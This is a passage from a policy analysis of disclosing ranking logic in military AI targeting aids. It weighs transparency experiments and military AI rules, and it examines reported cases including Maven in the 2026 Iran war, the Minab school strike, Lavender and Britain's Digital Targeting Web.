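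Officers also trusted the technology more when humans and AI shared control (0.68) than when it was fully autonomous (0.59) or manually operated. A decision aid with a human approver fits this preference, so the approver's presence may itself make officers more comfortable with the software. That would be reasonable if the approver catches the software's mistakes, but not if the approver mostly defers to it.

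Stated trust in a system is different from following its advice. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical military decisions, compared advice from a robot with advice from a human. Participants advised by the robot often questioned its moral understanding, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of them mentioned following it blindly. Those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, for example that fewer people would die.

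These reasons may well have been sincere, but only comparing decisions made with different advice, or with none, could show whether the robot had influenced the decisions.

### Showing operators the software's reasoning

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have tested something closer to disclosed ranking logic. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) studied how varying a software agent's transparency to the operator affected performance, trust and workload. Participants commanded a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles on missions.

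Results from this research are more favourable than those from many civilian experiments on explained AI advice. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) summarises two studies in which greater transparency could improve operators' performance and help them trust the agent to an appropriate degree, without increasing their workload.

Trust rose with transparency, but did not rise further when the display also showed the agent's uncertainty. That could be a good sign for a targeting aid, because if C's score depends on a doubtful report, showing the doubt should not make the approver trust the recommendation more.

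One possible reason for the better performance is that an operator can often use the agent's reasoning to check a plan. For example, if the software recommends sending a vehicle because it is the fastest, an operator who knows that the mission requires a quiet one can see what the software has overlooked. An approver could use a target's urgency score in the same way if she knew that the opportunity would last longer than the software assumed.

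Other experiments with software agents have had mixed results. Seeing an agent's reasoning has made operators less complacent, but adding information that made the situation ambiguous has made them more so. When operators already had more information about their surroundings, seeing the reasoning made little difference to their complacency. Greater transparency has also increased operators' trust without measurably improving their awareness of the situation. An approver affected in this way would trust the list more without understanding the targets any better.

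The finding on workload doesn't show whether approvers would have time to use a disclosure, because operators in the two studies reported how demanding the work felt, not how long it took. A display might feel no more demanding and still take another 20 seconds to read, which is a ninth of the time if an approver has three minutes.

### The experiment nobody seems to have published

No published experiment appears to have disclosed to people how software ranked a list of targets and then measured which ones they approved. The aircraft experiment is closest in its participants and decisions, since cadets received a recommendation and a message about its source. The experiments on uncrewed vehicles are closer in what they disclosed. The supermarket trial is closest in form, but the order of its list did not affect what people chose.

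Researchers could fairly easily adapt the aircraft experiment to test whether cadets judge a disclosed sorting rule or just follow the list. Each cadet would see a list of several aircraft instead of one at a time, with too little time to examine them all closely.

The researchers would also have to let the group that received no advice revise its answers. That group couldn't do so in the original experiment, so nobody knows how many of the people who changed their answers after receiving advice would have changed them anyway.

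A sample of 236 cadets would be enough to detect a large effect. If each made ten decisions, divided equally among four conditions (first place or random order, with or without a message about the rule), each condition would have 590 decisions. If first place normally raises approval by 20 percentage points, the margin of error on the effect remaining after disclosure would be nearly six points, or about 0.3 of the original effect. It would be wider in practice because decisions by the same cadet tend to resemble each other. The experiment could distinguish a disclosure that removed almost all of the influence from one that removed almost none, but it would need more cadets to show whether a disclosure had removed a quarter or a half.

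Cadets would be a sensible first group to test because they are easier to recruit than senior officers, but they have not spent years approving targets or months using the same software. War-college officers would be a better test of whether experience helps people set a ranking aside, and officers who already use a targeting aid would be better still.

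## What approvers are told in practice

Official rules on military AI call for disclosure of a system's method, a user who understands it, and a verified target. These are easy to confuse, but a force could achieve any one without the others. Its engineers may be able to audit every weight in a targeting aid that nobody has explained to the approvers. An approver who understands the weights may still authorise an attack on the wrong building if nobody has verified the target.

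### What the rules ask for

US Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, comes closest to covering ranked lists. Its 2023 version treats a weapon as semi-autonomous when a person chooses the targets, even if software finds, flags and prioritizes the candidates. Designers must make the controls understandable to trained operators and leave commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive applies to such weapons, also call for methods and data sources that relevant staff can audit. Even with a clear screen and an audited system, an approver might not learn why one target ranks above another. The directive also may not apply to a planning platform, because such a platform is not obviously a weapon.

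The Political Declaration on military AI, a non-binding text that the United States launched in 2023, similarly treats disclosure and understanding separately. Under it, states should make methods, data sources and documentation transparent to their own defence personnel. They should also train the people who use these systems, or approve their use, to understand the systems' limits and guard against automation bias. Neither provision requires the person who learns about the method to be the person who approves the target.

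Britain's 2022 policy goes further by requiring the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs. It also requires designers to build in the means of achieving that understanding. These requirements are closer to what De Marco and Douglas call actual awareness than to disclosure, although much depends on who decides what is "appropriate".

The United Nations talks in Geneva concern autonomous weapons, so even a strong agreement could leave out a decision aid with a human approver. Drafts have asked for human judgement and control suited to the context, which requires the user to have some understanding. According to Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, reports from the last preparatory meeting before the November 2026 review conference described how larger military powers had weakened the draft and removed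 key elements.

The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This recommendation concerns a weapon's effects more than how it works. The journalism network GIJN notes that the Committee has since urged states to keep AI in conflict firmly subordinate to human judgement.

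The law of war, as Human Rights Watch (2026) explains in its analysis of the war in Iran, requires an attacking force to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. These duties apply whether the target came from software, a staff officer or a card index.

| Text | Disclosed method | Understanding user | Verified target |
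|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | To relevant staff | Trained operators | Through the law of war |
| Political Declaration (2023) | To defence personnel | Those who use a system or approve its use | Through the law of war |
| British policy (2022) | As far as understanding requires | Relevant people | Through the law of war |
| Red Cross recommendations | Effects must be explainable | Yes | Humans must judge lawfulness |
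| Duty of precaution in attack | No | No | Yes, as far as feasible |

The last row is the oldest rule and the only one an approver can't satisfy by attending a course. Disclosure can affect what the rule requires. An officer who has no reason to doubt a record may have done everything feasible after one look at it. If the screen shows that the record is ten years old, checking a recent photograph is an obvious further step.

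American legislators have focused on who holds authority over lethal force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe a provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to the annual defence bill to keep that authority with humans. A commander can hold it in full without knowing anything about a ranking.

### Maven in the Iran war

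The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces planned their part, Operation Epic Fury, with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports in one display. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan writes that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The first figure comes from press reports and the second from US Central Command, which ran the campaign. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* mentions reports of nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, but one target can take several strikes, so the figures are not directly comparable.

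Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said publicly that AI tools helped his forces sift data in seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. The tools' part in choosing and ordering targets is less certain. According to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), Maven suggested targets during the planning, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, the Anthropic language model inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

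Others describe a smaller role for AI. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites come from lists that analysts have compiled over decades. On this account, Claude scans and summarises documents, and Maven can suggest targets and help planners with things like fuel and munitions. Under US doctrine, commanders decide whether to prioritise a target. These accounts could all be partly true if analysts supplied the sites, Maven scored them and commanders accepted or changed the order.

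The phrase "by importance" discloses at most the sorting rule. It doesn't specify who defined importance or whether the software also accounted for how certain each target's identification was. In the invented example of candidates A to D, sorting by importance alone would put B first, although B has the weakest identification.

If a force intends to hit all 1,000 sites on a list on the first day, a site's rank affects when it is attacked more than whether it is. Rank could still affect how carefully a tired reviewer reads each file, but getting onto the list matters most. The approver therefore needs to know how a site got onto the list and when anyone last checked it.

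Maven may give approvers something that looks like an explanation. According to Military Times, as cited by Drone Wars UK, the system automatically drafts a legal justification for each strike. The draft could help a lawyer who checks it against the evidence. But it would not reveal why the software suggested the site, and the experiments on persuasive explanations give some reason to worry about supplying a well-written justification for every target.

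An earlier use of Maven involved no list. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) draws on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* to describe the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven's image recognition detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat. He said they were labourers driving home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim. The commander could not have worked out who was in the vehicle from even a perfect explanation of how the software recognised it.

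On 16 September 2026, witnesses raised the problem of time with Congress and warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). As software takes a larger part in identifying and recommending targets, it also shortens the time a person has to intervene.

### The school at Minab

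On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026) recorded at least 157 deaths, the vast majority of them children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. As of June 2026, the United States had not officially admitted causing civilian harm there. However, US officials and others familiar with the military's preliminary inquiry told several news organisations that American forces were probably responsible.

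The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which show that a wall appeared between the building and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a legitimate military target, a classification that Just Security traces to the years when it was part of the base. Two sources told Reuters (2026) that outdated targeting data may have been behind the strike.

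An analyst flagged the change in 2019 using a digital intelligence tool, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report. That tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Reviewers looked at the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its record. Senator Tim Kaine instead wrote to the defence secretary that the analyst's concerns "were not heeded" and asked why the department had ignored them (Kaine, 2026). The difference affects who is to blame, because commanders could not have ignored a note that never reached them.

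They do seem to have received a more general warning. In July 2026, CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed alerts that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Cohen repeats the finding in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, citing two anonymous sources who said the motive was "expediency" and described a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The sources also considered the decision a direct cause of the strike on the school. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the alerts were part of the platform staff use to develop targets. The Pentagon has not confirmed any of this.

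Sources disagree about whether AI contributed. Albergotti's sources blame the people who maintained the lists, and argue that software comparing satellite images or searching the internet might have found the school. A former senior defence official cautioned the Washington Post against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved, because the site had probably been on a target list for years. But three people familiar with US vetting told the same paper that older targets may not have been rechecked because of the operation's speed and scale. So even if software did not choose the school, it could have contributed to the error by letting the force use an old list faster than anyone could check it.

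### Which disclosure could have exposed the error

Knowing the sorting rule or the weights would not have helped. A building listed in the database as part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base will rank high under almost any sensible weighting, and an approver who studied the formula would probably have agreed with it. A list of candidates below the cut-off would have drawn attention to other sites. A warning about the effect of order might have led someone to start from the bottom of the list, but the building's label would still have been wrong.

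Disclosing the inputs behind this candidate could have exposed the mistake, but only if the disclosure was detailed enough. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, according to The Decoder. Imagery from about 2019 would already have shown the wall, since the separation was complete by 2016. So the label was older than the imagery, and an approver told only the imagery's date would not have learned the label's age. A useful disclosure would have been something like "classified as military before 2016; nobody has confirmed the building's use since".

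Even a complete and accurate account of the software's inputs would have omitted the analyst's note, because the note was not one of them. An explanation of a system's inputs can't reveal missing evidence unless someone also asks which other databases might hold it. For Minab, linking the databases would have helped more than explaining the ranking.

An error rate might have helped in another way. To take an invented example, if the force had compared a random sample of 200 records with recent images and found 10 that were wrong, that would have suggested about 50 errors in a list of 1,000, without showing that the school was one of them. There was some reason to run such a test because, according to The Decoder, the US Government Accountability Office had criticised the database in 2020, and some target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

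A low failure rate can also mislead the approver who hears it. Drone Wars UK calculates that with 1,000 targets a day, even a 1% failure rate could cause ten incidents a day in which civilians die. An approver who considers one target at a time would have little reason to doubt a recommendation that is right 99 times out of 100, and only someone responsible for the whole list would see the ten daily incidents.

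If CNN's sources are right, the commanders received something between the third and fifth kinds of disclosure, a warning about the age of the data that may not have singled out the school. They went ahead anyway. They are unlikely to have misunderstood the warning, because "this intelligence is out of date" is easy to understand, and there is no sign that they tried to allow for the problem and failed. The reported motive suggests that they knowingly accepted the list, but accepting it for the sake of speed is different from examining it and finding it sound. Some participants in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments seem to have made a similar trade, with far less at stake, when checking brought too little benefit.

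A specific alert might have been harder to set aside than a general one. An officer warned that "a public map shows a school at these coordinates" has one file to reopen, rather than the thousand an officer would face after a warning that "many of these records are old." Some targeting experts want automated checks of this kind against services such as Google Maps. A specific alert also helped in the experiments on flat prices.

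### Israel's Lavender and Gospel

The best-known account of a military system that scores people is an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, which the magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published in April 2024. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him about a system called Lavender, which gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. They said that at its peak it marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer explained that how many people it marked depended on where the army set the cut-off.

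According to these officers, the army approved wide use of Lavender's list after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If a tenth of the names were wrong, the list would contain 3,700 mistakes, and checking the target's sex would catch only the women among them.

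On this account, people in the system knew the error rate found in testing, and the test seems to have reduced checking. The army may have understood this rate correctly. It reportedly accepted the rate for the list as a whole, which is a decision about policy, not about any particular name. The 20-second check could quickly catch one obvious kind of mistake, but it was no substitute for reading the evidence, which the officers said nobody required them to do.

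The Israeli army disputed this description. It denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. The Washington Institute nevertheless describes Lavender as a targeting system that helps generate recommendations. A database that cross-references sources can also produce a score, so the dispute may partly be about terminology, but the two sides plainly disagree about how much checking took place.

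The Gospel, a related system, recommends buildings and other structures. The army has been more open about how this system and its users work together. In late 2023 it described the aim as a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification of the target. A match is reassuring if the person decides without seeing the recommendation, but if they see it first, frequent agreement could equally mean that the software is accurate or that people are deferring to it.

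According to RUSI, Israel also "banks" targets before a conflict in AI-enabled databases that track and update thousands of them. This bears on Minab because, if the updating works, an approver has less need to notice an old record. The approver would still need to know which entries the software had failed to refresh.

### The British plans

Britain is building a Digital Targeting Web to connect sensors, databases and weapons, at a cost of more than £1 billion. Retired General Sir Richard Barrons, who co-wrote the 2025 Strategic Defence Review, told a parliamentary committee in July 2026 that the web would support decisions, "including ranking targets and allocating them to weapons systems". According to the ministry's description, cited by Parliament's science office, POST, the web assesses potential targets and helps people prioritise decisions by the threat each target poses. In one hypothetical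 example, drones approach a British base and human "deciders" at a headquarters confirm the threat.

The public already knows the general rule, which is to sort targets by threat. In Bovens's terms, this discloses the type of influence but not any instance of it. That may be enough for incoming drones, because the nearest and fastest are fairly obviously the most dangerous and an officer can check their positions. "Threat" is much harder to interpret for a depot or a person, where it could combine intentions, capabilities and guesses about the future.

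Britain's 2022 policy promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in selecting and attacking targets. Some officials want to make that involvement optional, according to a Financial Times article by Charles Clover quoted in the blog post *Lethal strikes without human approval* (2026). Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said there must always be a human in the loop but indicated that exceptional circumstances might justify machines making targeting decisions. In such cases there would be no approver to inform, and any disclosure would have to go to the commander who switched the system on.

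Members of the UK Ministry of Defence's former AI ethics panel wanted the ministry to explain and highlight the human's role as a legal and moral "point/node", according to the ministry's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025). The ministry has since replaced the panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group. Drone Wars UK interprets the change as a sign that the ministry prefers experts to ethics, though the new name alone is weak evidence of that.

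British officials disagree about how much the web changes. According to UK Defence Journal's summary of the RUSI paper, one senior policymaker called modern targeting policy "nothing fundamentally different" from that of recent decades. RUSI's researchers worry more about numerical goals, which they think could displace human perception and judgement. They cite a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. Spending five minutes on each would take 250 hours of work a day, or 25 people working ten hours each.

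### How long an approver could spend on a disclosure

The reported figures for Iran allow a similar estimate of the time available for each approval:

seconds per target = number of approvers × hours each × 3,600 ÷ number of targets

The estimate assumes that every target gets a separate approval and an equal share of the time, and that approvers work ten hours a day and do nothing else. It also assumes exactly 1,000 targets on the first-day list. The reported number is "more than 1,000", so the true time per target would be somewhat shorter. The last assumption is that the review takes place in the 48 hours before the strikes, because Albergotti describes human reviewers looking over targets 24 to 48 hours ahead. The table also includes a two-week review and an average for the whole campaign.

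| Targets | Time for review | Approvers | Time per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 days | 1 | 72 seconds |
| 1,000 | 2 days | 5 | 6 minutes |
| 1,000 | 2 days | 25 | 30 minutes |
| 1,000 | 2 weeks | 1 | 8.4 minutes |
| 13,000 | 38 days | 1 | 1.8 minutes |
| 13,000 | 38 days | 5 | 8.8 minutes |

In 72 seconds, an approver could read the age and source of the main evidence but could do little about them. In six minutes, the approver could also compare a recent photograph with an old one, which might have been enough to notice the wall and the separate entrance at Minab. Checking whether a formula's weights fit the commander's guidance takes longer, but an approver would need to do it only once for the whole list.

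Five people could have given every target on the first day's list a six-minute review, so speed alone doesn't appear to have made a proper check impossible. But the force may have been short of skilled reviewers. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career and that by 2017 he could barely find people for these jobs.

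Analysts can also do some of the checking before a war is imminent. Specialists designate buildings as targets years ahead but may not look at them again until someone considers a strike, according to a former senior defence official cited in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. Checking 1,000 records once a year, at five minutes each, would take one analyst about 83 hours, or two working weeks. The full database is larger, and some checks would take far longer. Still, much of the time shortage on the first day came from decisions people had made in earlier years.

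Extra reviewers do not give the final approver more time. A three-star commander usually approves US targets, according to the Washington Post, and has other duties. If one commander spent four hours on the list of 1,000, each target would get 14 seconds, less than the reported 20 seconds for Lavender. A commander with so little time is approving the staff's work, and may do so responsibly if the staff have checked each file and report their doubts. The reviewers should then see the inputs, while the commander needs to know how many files the staff checked and which warnings remain unresolved.

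Approvers may also have much less time than these averages suggest. Mobile targets appear without notice, and the commander in Syria in 2019 had no two-day review. Brennan argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. For fleeting targets, that knowledge has to come from training and testing beforehand, because explanations shown during the decision would come too late.

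### Whether disclosure only moves the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person who takes the blame protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, where the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to handle an unfamiliar situation.

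Disclosing the ranking logic could put an approver in the same position. An officer who approves the wrong target could no longer say that nobody explained the list, because the contractor could reply that the explanation was on the screen. If the officer had 72 seconds, couldn't postpone the strike and couldn't see the original evidence, the disclosure would change who looks guilty without changing what anyone could do. Palantir already maintains that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. That may describe the law accurately, but it also serves the company's interests.

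The objection is weaker for senior commanders. If CNN's sources are right, the people who bypassed the alerts before the Minab strike could have ordered a new check or left doubtful sites off the first day's list. That control would mean that blaming them for ignoring the warning does not make them a crumple zone. A junior reviewer who was blamed after seeing the same alert, but had no authority to stop anything, might become one. A fair rule would therefore tie responsibility for a disclosed problem to the power to act on it, including the power to delay approval without damaging one's career.

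Disclosure also helps assign responsibility. Nobody can hold an approver properly to account for a judgement without knowing which facts the approver had. If the screen hides the age of a record, an officer who approves the target may be blameless, and so may the analyst who entered the record correctly years earlier and the engineer who built the software. Disclosure makes it possible to distinguish an officer who never had the facts from one who had them and went ahead. It need not excuse anybody else. A commander who ignores a warning and an agency that lets its records go out of date could both be fully responsible, like Frankfurt's two people at separate light switches.

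Approvers have a duty to verify a target whether or not the screen discloses anything that helps them do so. A dated record makes it easier to verify a target, but also easier to prove that an officer failed to. Officers who expect to carry out the duty have reason to want the help, even if the possibility of such proof makes them uneasy.

The alerts may have created a record of what the approvers knew, but that record is useful as proof only to people who can see it, and the organisation that approved the strike controlled it. In July, Kaine asked the Pentagon what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and when it would release its report on Minab. Investigators had submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to Cohen, and the command had let only a handful of officers see the interviews.
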